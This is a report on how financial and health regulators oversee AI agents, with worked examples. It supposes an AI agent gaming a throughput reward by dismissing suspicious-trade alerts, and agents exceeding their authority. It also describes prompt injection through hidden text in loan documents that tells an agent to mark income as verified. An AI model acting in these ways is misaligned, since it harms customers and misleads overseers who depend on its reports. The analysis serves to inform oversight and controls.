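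Suppose a bank's agent answers complaints and can refund fees of up to $100. Under the purpose pillar, an examiner might ask whether the bank has written down that the agent may refund fees but may not waive loan interest. Under risk, the examiner would ask what a wrong refund costs and whether the bank can recover the money. Control includes technical limits, such as whether the refund system itself rejects a request for $101 or relies on the agent to stay within the limit. Morrison Foerster notes that an examiner may treat how many permissions and tools an agent has as part of the attack surface, the points where an intruder could get in. For example, a refund agent that can also change postal addresses gives a fraudster more to exploit.

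Oversight requires a named owner and suitable measurements. The framework distinguishes average performance from rare events that could cause serious harm, which matters for agents. If the refund agent handles 50,000 complaints a month and gets 99.9% right, it still makes 50 mistakes. These are trivial if each refund is $10 too high, but if they all go to accounts controlled by one fraudster, that suggests somebody has found a way to manipulate the agent. The average is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the fraud.

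For resilience, the bank would need a way to suspend the agent and continue answering complaints without it. Under the assurance pillar, the bank would also need to prove that these arrangements work, including at any vendor that supplies the underlying model.

The framework partly reverses the April exclusion. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC now considers that certain model risk management principles "may be instructive" for agents, if the bank adapts them. For example, a bank might test more often if a vendor continuously updates the model, or run the same case many times if the system's answers vary. Work that a bank's existing validation team did on agents after April can therefore still be useful.

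### How the OCC ranks an agent's risk

The OCC suggests that a bank may classify each use of AI by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how far the bank has handed the choice or the act to the software. More detailed factors include whether the bank can reverse an action, how sensitive the data are, how broad the agent's permissions are and which other systems depend on it. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that higher-consequence uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

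Technical sophistication is not among the main factors. Some numbers would make it easier to assess the OCC's comparison between a simple agent that can initiate transactions and a sophisticated drafting model.

Suppose the simple agent moves $10,000 from a business customer's savings whenever her current account falls below $5,000. One night it reads an incomplete balance file and treats 2,000 accounts as nearly empty. By morning it has moved $20 million, and some customers have lost interest on their savings or broken the terms of a savings account. The consequences are large, and the bank had left the whole task to the software with nobody monitoring it.

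The drafting model is far more capable, but the bank has transferred very little agency to it, and an error in a memo has no effect until an employee reads the memo and acts on it. The simple agent belongs in the higher tier on all three factors.

Small changes to either system could reverse the order. If the bank lets the drafting model email customers directly, the same model can make 2,000 false promises overnight. If the bank limits the savings agent to $500 per customer and holds each transfer until noon the next day, staff have time to cancel mistaken transfers. The bank therefore has to classify each use together with its permissions, and do so again when either changes. Morrison Foerster's summary includes reassessment after material changes.

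This approach has a weakness, because an agent's sophistication affects how well a bank can predict the consequences of using it. The savings agent can do only one thing, so a tester can check nearly every situation it will meet. A language-model agent with the same permission might make the transfer in circumstances nobody tested, perhaps because a customer's email led it to treat an account as in danger. The OCC allows for this indirectly by listing unpredictability as a reason to adapt validation. A bank that looked only at the three main factors could mistakenly place both agents in the same tier and test them equally.

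Because the framework sets no enforceable standards, it is worded in terms of what a bank "may" document, "could" consider or "may" assess. The OCC instructs examiners not to treat SI as a separate risk category, and it does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite (a stated amount of risk they will accept) for it. The risk from a payment agent belongs under operational risk, and the risk from a lending agent under credit and compliance risk, alongside the same risks from staff and older software. This prevents a bank from leaving agents to an AI committee while the payments department ignores them. It also means that the bank does not need to produce a single figure showing how much it relies on agents overall.

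The framework applies only to institutions that the OCC supervises. These include most of the largest American banks, but state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September the state supervisors' umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. The questions examiners ask an American bank about AI may therefore depend on whether its charter is federal or state.

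### What FINRA has told brokerage firms

FINRA's main texts on agents are its 2026 oversight report and Ruppert's follow-up article from January. Ruppert repeats seven risks from the report:

- the agent acts without a person validating or approving the action
- it exceeds the authority the user gave or meant to give
- its many reasoning steps make an outcome hard to trace or explain
- it stores, discloses or misuses sensitive data
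- it lacks the specialist knowledge that a task needs
- a badly designed reward leads it to choices that hurt investors, firms or markets
- it inherits the usual faults of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts

The risk from rewards is the least familiar in brokerage supervision. Suppose a firm tunes an agent to review alerts about suspicious trades and measures its success by the number it resolves per hour. Dismissing an alert takes less time than investigating it, so the tuning favours dismissal. The agent would look efficient in weekly reports while missing insider trading, even if it never exceeded its authority or leaked data.

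Ruppert also describes six types of agent that firms have begun to explore: those that talk with customers, write software, detect fraud, monitor trades and money laundering, automate business processes, and execute trades. FINRA hopes the list will establish common terminology. FINRA sets no separate requirements for any type, and Ruppert's disclaimer refers firms to the existing rules.

The central rule, FINRA Rule 3110, requires each member firm to maintain a supervisory system, with written procedures and responsible people, that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's rules. Rule 3120 requires each member firm to test those procedures, amend them where the tests show a need, and report to senior management at least once a year. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks either rule.

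Under Rule 3110, the firm would write down which alerts the alert agent may close and which supervisor is responsible for them. Under Rule 3120, it might then have an experienced analyst review 500 closed alerts. If 15 of them should have been investigated, the error rate is 3%. At that rate, a firm that closes 40,000 alerts a year would expect to have wrongly closed about 1,200, and would find it hard to defend leaving the procedure unchanged.

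The rules fit agents imperfectly because FINRA wrote them for people. Rule 3110 covers the activities of a firm's "associated persons", such as brokers, whom the firm can train, question and dismiss. An agent is not an associated person and cannot take a qualification exam, so the firm must link its conduct to an associated person, usually the employee who uses it or the supervisor of that line of business. This is simple when the agent assists one broker, but harder when a technology department configured it and 200 brokers use it, because there may be no sales supervisor who understands how it works.

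The "reasonably designed" standard is also flexible. A five-person firm and a global bank can adopt different controls, and FINRA does not have to rewrite the standard whenever the technology changes. But a firm may learn that its controls were unreasonable only from an examination or a disciplinary case. FINRA's 2024 notice on generative AI reduces this uncertainty a little. It advises firms that use such tools in their supervisory systems to have procedures that address model risk, data privacy and integrity, and the tools' reliability and accuracy.

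### The Securities and Exchange Commission's older rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA and regulates investment advisers, whom FINRA does not cover. Several SEC rules that predate AI agents apply to what agents do.

The market access rule of 2010 fits trading agents most closely. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits, and must keep those controls under its direct and exclusive control. The rule applies whether a trader, an algorithm or an agent originates the order. Telling the agent to keep orders below $1 million would be a weak way to comply, because the agent could misread or override the instruction. A separate program that rejects larger orders would be much stronger.

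In August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC charged Knight in 2013 with breaking the market access rule, and the firm paid $12 million to settle. The charge was based on missing safeguards around the software, so the SEC did not have to show that anybody intended the trades. The same reasoning would readily apply to an agent.

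Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to serve their clients' best interest and disclose conflicts. In 2017, SEC staff issued guidance that treated "robo-advisers", programs that choose portfolios based on clients' answers to a questionnaire, as subject to the same duty as human advisers. An agent that manages a client's portfolio raises the same issues of disclosure and suitability, with the added difficulty that it may change its approach from one client to the next.

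The SEC tried to go further in July 2023, when it proposed that brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when they use predictive technology to guide investors. The rule would have covered an agent that steered customers towards products that paid the firm more, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. In March 2024 the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions also paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. These steps concerned AI and automation in general, and none of them established how much a firm may delegate to an agent.

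### The FCA's approach in the United Kingdom

The FCA approached agents with more established rules and a longer public debate. In December 2025 Jessica Rusu, a senior FCA official, said the regulator would use its senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, and the Consumer Duty to protect customers (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). The FCA has also let firms experiment in an AI "sandbox" and in supervised live tests, which The Star says is partly why British banks lead European rivals in trials of customer-facing agents.

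In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review concluded that existing rules are a strong foundation but will come under growing pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. It recommended a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of the framework. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports seven recommendations and notes the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty will stay unchanged, although the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA also planned to review the regulatory perimeter within three to six months and to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

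For the agents that the FCA page of 24 November addresses, the regulator's existing rules supply four main tests.

An unlicensed app can end up carrying out activities that require authorisation. An authorised firm that adds an agent faces a milder version of the same problem, because its permission covers only certain activities. A firm with permission to arrange insurance, for example, cannot let its agent arrange mortgages just because a customer asks.

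The Consumer Duty governs how a firm designs and sells the agent. As the FCA explains in its general approach to AI, firms must design products that meet their target customers' needs and give fair value, communicate in a way customers can use, and provide adequate support. For example, a bank might offer retail customers an agent that moves spare cash into savings each week. The bank would have to decide whom the agent suits, which might exclude people with irregular incomes who could need the cash within days. If the agent earned a typical customer £3 a month in extra interest, a £5 monthly fee would be poor value. Customers would have to understand that the agent won't ask them before each transfer, and they would have to be able to stop it and get help if a transfer left them short of rent.

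Agents also make the Duty's standard of foreseeable harm difficult to apply, because a bank may know that agents can fail in a certain way without foreseeing the particular steps that lead one to empty an account. Regulators and consultants have publicly described agents that exceed their authority or take unexpected actions to reach a goal. A bank that knows of this type of failure will struggle to argue that an instance of it was unforeseeable, particularly if it set no limit on how much money the agent could move.

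Under the senior managers regime, a firm assigns responsibilities to named executives. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the FCA can act against her personally if it shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It is harder to determine which steps are reasonable when an outside company supplied the agent and she cannot inspect its model. She could at least insist on limits that the firm enforces itself, test the agent before launch, and read the reports about its errors. When the UK extended the regime to most financial firms in 2019, it left out payment and electronic money institutions, which are obvious users of payment agents.

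Operational resilience rules require banks and many other firms to identify their important business services, set the maximum disruption they could tolerate for each, and test whether they can stay within it. Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle all requests to block stolen cards and sets a limit of two hours. If the supplier's model fails, the bank needs enough trained staff to take over within two hours, and it is less likely to have them the longer the agent has done the job. If the agent malfunctions but keeps running, the bank may have to shut it down to prevent it from blocking the wrong cards, and the two-hour limit then runs from the shutdown.

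According to the law blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA found in September that some firms using advanced AI in cyber defence already limit what models may do, require human approval for higher-risk actions, and control access to sensitive systems and data. Some firms began with narrow deployments to test whether they were ready for more. The FCA also found that boards and risk committees may need a clearer view of how advanced AI affects their dependence on suppliers. The findings concern cybersecurity, but the same safeguards would suit an agent that makes payments.

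### Comparing the three regulators

The OCC has published the most detailed text on agents, but that text binds banks the least. FINRA and the FCA can enforce broad rules that they did not write for agents.

| | OCC | FINRA | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | National banks and federal savings associations | Member brokerage firms | Authorised financial firms, with expectations for technology providers and social media platforms |
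| Force of the text on agents | None for banks; it guides examiners | None; it shares observations | It sets out expectations, but the binding duties come from existing law and rules |
| Binding rules behind it | Banking and consumer law; the ban on unsafe or unsound practices | Rules 3110 and 3120; securities law | Authorisation; Consumer Duty; senior managers regime; operational resilience |
| Specificity about agents | High: sixteen components and a method for risk tiers | Moderate: seven risks and six types of agent | Low in the binding rules, which focus mostly on outcomes and responsibility |

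Suppose an agent at a national bank mistakenly moves money out of 3,000 customers' savings accounts, and the bank repays them within a week. An OCC examiner could use the framework to find out why nobody had capped the transfers, but could not cite the bank for departing from it. To go further, the examiner would need to find a breach of law or a practice that meets the new definition of unsafe or unsound.

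If the same thing happened at a bank in Leeds, the FCA could investigate whether the bank had broken the Consumer Duty by failing to avoid foreseeable harm, and whether the responsible executive had taken reasonable steps. Prompt repayment would count in the bank's favour but would not settle either question. A brokerage firm whose agent bought the wrong fund for 3,000 clients would have to show FINRA that its supervisory system was reasonably designed, and its Rule 3120 test records would be among the first evidence it produced.

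## What housing finance bodies require of lenders that use AI

American mortgage lenders have to follow AI rules set by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two of their largest customers. Congress created the two companies to keep money flowing into home loans. They buy mortgages from lenders, bundle most of them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. A lender that sells a loan gets its cash back and can lend it again. Many non-bank lenders have no deposits to lend from, so they depend on these sales.

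A firm that sells loans to either company, or collects borrowers' payments for it (servicing), must accept a contract that includes the company's guide. The companies can amend their guides by bulletin or letter. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced AI requirements for lenders on 3 December 2025, and *Guide Bulletin 2025-17* (2025) did the same for servicers a week later. Section 1302.8 of Freddie Mac's guide, which contains most of these requirements, took effect on 3 March 2026. Fannie Mae's shorter letter, LL-2026-04, took effect on 6 August.

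### The regulator behind the two companies

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and took control of both during the mortgage crisis of 2008. FHFA (2025) says its mission is to ensure that they operate safely and soundly and remain a reliable source of money for housing finance. It does not supervise the lenders that sell mortgages to them.

The FHFA's main text on AI is Advisory Bulletin 2022-02, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Risk Management* (2022). Orrick's *FHFA releases AI/ML risk management guidance for GSEs* (2022) describes it as the first public guidance from a US financial regulator to focus on managing AI risks. The FHFA asked Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to make people responsible for what AI systems produce, keep an inventory of their AI uses and require transparency in vendor contracts. It also expected them to validate every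 AI model and noted that they might have to adapt their methods for chatbots. In April 2026, by contrast, the bank agencies left generative and agentic models out of their model guidance.

The bulletin, which the FHFA revised in May 2025, is supervisory guidance for the two companies and places no duty on lenders. Neither company cites it when announcing its AI rules, but MortgageOrb's *FHFA Directs GSEs to Improve Their Risk Management Frameworks* reports that the FHFA told both, in its 2025 objectives, to improve how they manage AI risk. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*, by lawyers at Harris Beach Murtha, describes the lender rules as turning federal regulators' warnings into concrete requirements.

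### What Freddie Mac requires

Section 1302.8 applies to AI that a firm uses to make loans it sells to Freddie Mac or to service loans for Freddie Mac. Since 1 July 2026, section 2.30 of Freddie Mac's separate guide for apartment building lenders has contained very similar terms. Freddie Mac's *Appendix B to April 21, 2026 Bulletin* (2026) gives their exact wording.

A firm may use AI only if it has written policies that senior management has approved. Under section 1302.8, the approvers must include at least the chief information, technology, information security or risk officer, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, a law firm's comparison of the two companies' rules. The policies must also have an owner who reviews them at least once a year. An executive who has approved the policies will find it hard to claim later that she didn't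 know the technology department had adopted an agent.

The firm must also have processes for "the mapping, measuring and managing of AI risks", according to the new section as quoted in National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*. Freddie Mac took this phrase almost unchanged from *Govern*, part of a voluntary framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Lenders could ignore the framework until Freddie Mac put its wording into their contracts. However, NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every kind, so it sets no minimum for mortgage lending. Each firm decides how much risk management it needs based on its own tolerance for risk.

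The security requirements are more concrete. Firms must assess their AI for threats such as data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model go wrong. They must monitor their systems for performance, security breaches and bias, and conduct regular internal and external audits. Some audits must check compliance with information security standards like NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001, but an agent could pass those audits and still misread one payslip in twenty. Freddie Mac likewise lists section 1302.8 under "Cyber Risk" in its sample scope for reviews of lenders, alongside disaster recovery and privacy.

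Firms must separate duties to prevent conflicts of interest. At a lender, this might mean that the employee who collects an applicant's documents does not also approve the loan. But the detailed terms in section 2.30 cover the staff who manage AI risk, whose roles and lines of communication the firm must document. They do not settle whether a single AI agent may collect the documents, calculate the applicant's income and recommend approval.

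The indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, has the largest financial consequences of any clause. KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI* (2025) ranks it above all the other new requirements. In the multifamily version, the firm must cover any loss, damages or legal fees "arising directly or indirectly out of or relating to" its use of AI, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. Freddie Mac does not have to show that the firm was careless. An older indemnity, in Freddie Mac's *Compliance with applicable law* (2016), covers only losses from a firm's violation of the law. The AI clause can therefore make a firm pay for an agent's arithmetic mistake that breaks no law, which the older clause would not cover.

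### Fannie Mae's shorter letter

Fannie Mae's two-page *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) shares Freddie Mac's basic approach but leaves out most of the specific controls.

| | Freddie Mac, section 1302.8 | Fannie Mae, LL-2026-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies with a named owner | Yes | Yes |
| Approval by senior executives | Yes | Not mentioned |
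| Assessment of specific AI threats | Yes | Not mentioned; general security rules apply |
| Audits against named standards | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Separation of duties | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Vendors' AI | The lender remains responsible | The lender's controls must be "no less protective" than the letter |
| Disclosure on request | Yes | Yes |
| Indemnity for AI | Yes | None in the letter |

Fannie Mae's vendor clause is the more explicit of the two, and it matters because lenders often buy their AI from software companies. A mid-sized lender may have to check two or three dozen vendors, according to *Mortgage Sellers and Servicers* (2026), a blog post by Ncontracts, which sells vendor-management software. The vendors have no contract with Fannie Mae, so the lender has to negotiate with them for the test results and access it needs.

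Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-13* (2025) requires vendors that handle its data or support critical services to have a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines how a company's controls worked over a period. National Mortgage Professional's *AI Vendor Audits* calls such a report "necessary but no longer sufficient". The report might show who could access the agent's servers, but not how often the agent miscalculated overtime pay.

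Under both companies' rules, a firm must promptly disclose on request what types of AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Either company can also ask for any other information it requires. National Mortgage Professional's *The Real AI Deadline Isn’t August 6* argues that such a request is the real test, since a lender does not control when it arrives. A firm with a well-written policy could still fail that test if it cannot connect each use of AI to an approval, test results and checks on the vendor.

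### How the clauses apply to an agent

Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's terms cover AI agents because they apply to any AI that a firm uses in connection with making or servicing the loans concerned. However, neither Fannie Mae's letter nor section 2.30 of Freddie Mac's multifamily guide mentions agents or autonomy, and the summaries of section 1302.8 by Cooley, KPMG and Harris Beach Murtha describe no clause about either. Ncontracts notes that Freddie Mac's guide does not define AI.

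Suppose a lender's agent asks an applicant for payslips and bank statements, calculates her monthly income and texts her when a page is missing. The documents come from outside the firm, so any of them could contain hidden text telling the agent to mark the income as verified, an attack called prompt injection. Section 2.30 covers it under adversarial inputs, and National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking* reports that industry summaries of the single-family rules list it by name. The lender therefore has to test for it. Neither company specifies what the agent should do when it finds a suspicious document, such as stop work or alert an employee.

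The agent then counts a one-off bonus as regular pay and records the applicant's monthly income as $9,000 instead of $7,500. Her debt payments of $3,600 a month therefore appear to take up 40% of her income, when they really take up 48%. Freddie Mac requires the lender to monitor for errors like this, but neither company sets a maximum error rate or requires a person to check the figure before the lender relies on it. The new rules also don't specify where automation should end and a person should take over, though they may prompt lenders to discuss it. Joe Sorbello of the software firm Lender Toolkit told National Mortgage News that the rules help lenders determine this.

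When the agent texts the applicant, the most important clause is the general duty to comply with applicable law. Lawyers at Harris Beach Murtha cite the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which governs automated calls and texts, and state laws that require firms to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. Breaking one of these laws can also breach the lender's contract. Neither company's clauses specify what the agent may promise, or whether the lender must honour the offer if the agent tells the applicant that her loan is approved or offers a struggling borrower lower payments.

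The agent also needs access to the lender's systems. Freddie Mac's multifamily guide requires multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code on a phone, for all access to its data. If an employee logs in and the agent works under her credentials, the firm may meet this requirement but record the agent's actions as hers.

The FHFA's 2022 bulletin deals with some of these problems better than the lender rules do. The agency suggested manual overrides for automated processes that go wrong, and records of data lineage, meaning how data changed as it moved through a system. Fannie Mae's letter and section 2.30 include neither. A lender could adopt both, but the bulletin does not require it to.

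### Why a contract can bind more tightly than guidance

Freddie Mac needs only a breach of contract to make a lender fix a badly controlled AI agent, whereas an OCC examiner has to find a breach of law or an unsafe or unsound practice to make a bank do so.

Freddie Mac can decline to buy a loan if it finds a breach beforehand, and can make the lender buy the loan back if it finds one afterwards. Ncontracts warns that missing records about an AI tool could be enough, even if the tool worked as intended. A lender that has to repurchase a $400,000 mortgage must find that much in cash. If the borrower has defaulted and the house sells for $310,000, the lender loses $90,000 before costs. If an agent made the same mistake on 200 such loans, the lender could have to find $80 million, even if most of the borrowers were paying on time.

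A firm can also lose the right to sell or service loans. Lenders Compliance Group's *Freddie Mac Deadline* (2026) lists suspension and termination among possible penalties for severe or repeated failures. Under Freddie Mac's multifamily guide, an audited firm has five business days to respond to the draft report with a plan to fix each problem. If it does not resolve a finding within 180 days of the final report, Freddie Mac may audit it more often or impose probation, suspension or termination. Termination could be worse than a fine for a lender that depends on selling its loans.

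Lenders Compliance Group sells AI policies and Ncontracts sells compliance software, so their commentary on these penalties warrants some caution. Section 2.30 does not ban "black box" systems, and Cooley's summary of section 1302.8 does not mention a ban, although Lenders Compliance Group tells its clients that Freddie Mac prohibits them. It is unclear how often Freddie Mac will demand repurchases over AI governance alone.

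The AI indemnity gives lenders a strong reason to control their agents, since they choose the agents and can test them before use. It could also discourage lenders from using an agent that makes fewer mistakes than their staff, because it does not cover purely human errors. In 2025 research by National Mortgage News' parent company, 38% of companies said they were introducing AI slowly and deliberately. Sorbello expects clear rules to reduce this hesitation. That seems plausible for document-sorting tools, where losses would be small, but less so for an agent whose income figures determine whether a loan qualifies for sale.

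### Whom the contract protects

The contract mainly protects Freddie Mac, which buys the loan. Suppose the agent makes the opposite mistake and leaves out the applicant's regular overtime pay, so the lender refuses her a loan. Freddie Mac then has no loan to buy, so it loses nothing and has no reason to claim under the indemnity. Its AI terms do not apply either, because they cover the making of mortgages that firms sell to it. The applicant is not a party to the contract, so she has to rely on other law, such as the federal right to specific reasons for a refusal or Colorado's rules on automated loan decisions.

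The rules also do not apply to a loan a bank makes and keeps on its own books, unless the bank services it for one of the companies. A bank could therefore use the same agent on two loans and have Freddie Mac's terms apply to only one, although it would probably follow one policy for both.

Even for the buyer, an indemnity is worth only as much as the lender can pay. If 40 small lenders use the same vendor's agent and a faulty update overstates incomes at all of them, Freddie Mac will have claims against all 40 at once, and some may fail. The FHFA's bulletin identifies the risk of relying on a few AI vendors, but the indemnity leaves each lender to deal with its vendor separately.

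In November 2024, the FHFA tried to use these contracts to protect consumers more directly. It issued a bulletin requiring Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to certify compliance with laws against unfair or deceptive practices, partly by reviewing how their lenders treated consumers, according to MBA Newslink's *FHFA Responds to MBA’s Recommendation; Rescinds Advisory Bulletin on UDAP Prohibitions*. Lenders objected that this blurred the line between a regulator and a market participant, as Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac no longer required to police UDAP* reports. The FHFA withdrew the bulletin in March 2025, according to National Law Review's *FHFA Rescinds UDAP Oversight Bulletin and SPCP-Based Renter Protections* (2025). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can still require lenders that use AI to comply with consumer law, but no longer have to do those reviews.

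## What health regulators expect of agents

No American regulator oversees everything an AI agent does for a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Medicare and state insurance rules govern what an insurer pays for, state licensing law determines who may practise medicine, and federal privacy law protects patients' records.

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that her blood pressure tablets run out on Friday and that she feels dizzy when she stands up. The clinic's agent reads her record, judges how urgent the message is, drafts a prescription renewal and books a visit. A good doctor would consider the last three tasks together, because the tablets may be causing the dizziness, but the law mostly treats them separately.

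### Clinical software the FDA leaves alone

The FDA regulates only a subset of AI applications in health care as devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded administrative software, including software for appointment schedules, and some clinical decision support, which helps a professional decide about a patient's care. Decision support has to meet four conditions to qualify:

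- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline
- it gives its recommendations to a health professional
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software

The draft renewal could meet all four conditions if the agent shows the doctor the current dose, the latest blood test and the guideline it applied. In January 2026 the FDA also said it would not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the FDA as relaxing oversight of tools whose output clinicians can review themselves.

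The fourth condition concerns what the software allows the doctor to do, so the software can still qualify even if she approves 300 drafts a day at five seconds each and reviews almost nothing.

The exclusion no longer applies once the agent sends the renewal to the pharmacy itself, because no professional receives a recommendation. It doesn't cover advice to patients either, so an agent that tells the woman her dizziness can wait until next week may be a device. However, the FDA often chooses not to enforce its rules against low-risk software.

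### What the FDA has published about agents

The main federal health document that discusses agents is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. The FDA proposes to judge a function's risk by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The clinic's agent could operate at any of the four levels of independence:

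| Level of independence | What the clinic's agent might do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | List common causes of dizziness |
| Action-directing information | Tell the patient to come in today |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Send the renewal after a doctor approves it |
| Fully autonomous action | Send the renewal without asking anyone |

An agent's risk depends on more than how independently it acts. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, reports that the FDA ranks autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice about whether chest pain needs an emergency visit ranks high even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive,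 and an agent that sends everybody to the emergency department also fails.

The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents. Some agents may not be medical devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is asking whether agents need extra evaluation because they take several steps, use outside tools and leave people fewer chances to review their work.

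Innolitics describes one proposed group of agent-specific tests, which would check whether an agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool has failed, and stops for a person before an irreversible step. For example, a tester could make the pharmacy system return an error after accepting a renewal, then see whether the agent sends the order twice.

The paper has no legal force. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Covington, another law firm, thinks formal policy could take months or years, because key guidance came only years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

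The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two measures of risk but wants the FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device from the framework. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

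### Does an agent fit a fixed intended use?

The FDA reviews a device for a stated intended use, such as "helps clinic staff prioritise messages from adult patients". A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits a machine that stays the same for years, but AI developers may want to update their products every few weeks.

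A predetermined change control plan reduces this problem. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to Covington, the agency authorised the first plans as early as 2020, before Congress gave it express power to do so in 2022.

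Suppose the maker of a message-triage agent plans to replace its language model twice a year. The plan might require each new version to recognise at least 98% of the emergencies in 2,000 test messages and to mark no more than 10% of routine messages as urgent. If a version passes, the maker can release it the same day. A version that also recommends insulin doses needs a new submission however well it performs, because the plan cannot extend the intended use that far.

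These plans work less well when someone other than the manufacturer makes the change. If the language model's supplier updates it without notice, the manufacturer can't test the new version before patients encounter it. The FDA asks in its paper how manufacturers should detect such changes. A manufacturer could negotiate to keep a fixed version of the model, or run the 2,000 test messages every night.

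An agent that takes different steps for different patients can vary in its behaviour even though nobody has changed the device. It can still have a fixed intended use, because the intended use determines what the agent is for and doesn't have to prescribe the order of its steps. Showing that the agent is safe is harder, because an agent with six tools can make eight tool calls in about 1.7 million different sequences, before counting anything patients might write. The FDA acknowledges, in a passage that RAPS quotes, that testing methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI.

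The FDA proposes assessing these devices much as medicine assesses doctors, who are not tested on every patient they might meet. Manufacturers would test the finished product on a range of skills, then confirm the results with real cases, supervised trials or "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA does not explain how a manufacturer should specify what a device with variable outputs must do. Without that specification, it is hard to define what counts as passing.

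The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has lobbied for this since 2024, argues that a study before launch tests one frozen version, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. This argument is persuasive for an agent that drafts text for a doctor but weaker for one that acts alone, since monitoring may detect a dangerous prescription only after the patient has taken it. Lenz adds that the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers and that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice.

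The FDA has cleared at least one narrow product, a function from UpDoc, which uses AI to follow up with patients between visits. According to Innolitics, the function, cleared in December 2025, converses with patients but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. That design fits the existing review because the language model does not devise the treatment. An agent that a hospital could connect to any system and use for any task would fit much less well.

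### Utah's test of AI prescription renewal

States license doctors, and Utah has used that power to let an AI system do part of their job. Under a 2024 law, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that agrees to safeguards and monitoring. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers prescription renewals by the telehealth company Doctronic. Although the agreement is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

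The patient first proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. Doctronic's system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and whether she has had the right blood tests. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The permitted list has about 190 medicines, including blood thinners, antidepressants and vitamins.

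The agreement gives the system more independence in stages:

| Phase | Cases | What the AI may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Interview the patient and recommend; a doctor approves before the pharmacy receives anything |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Send the renewal; a doctor reviews every case afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | Send the renewal; doctors review 5–10% of cases each month |

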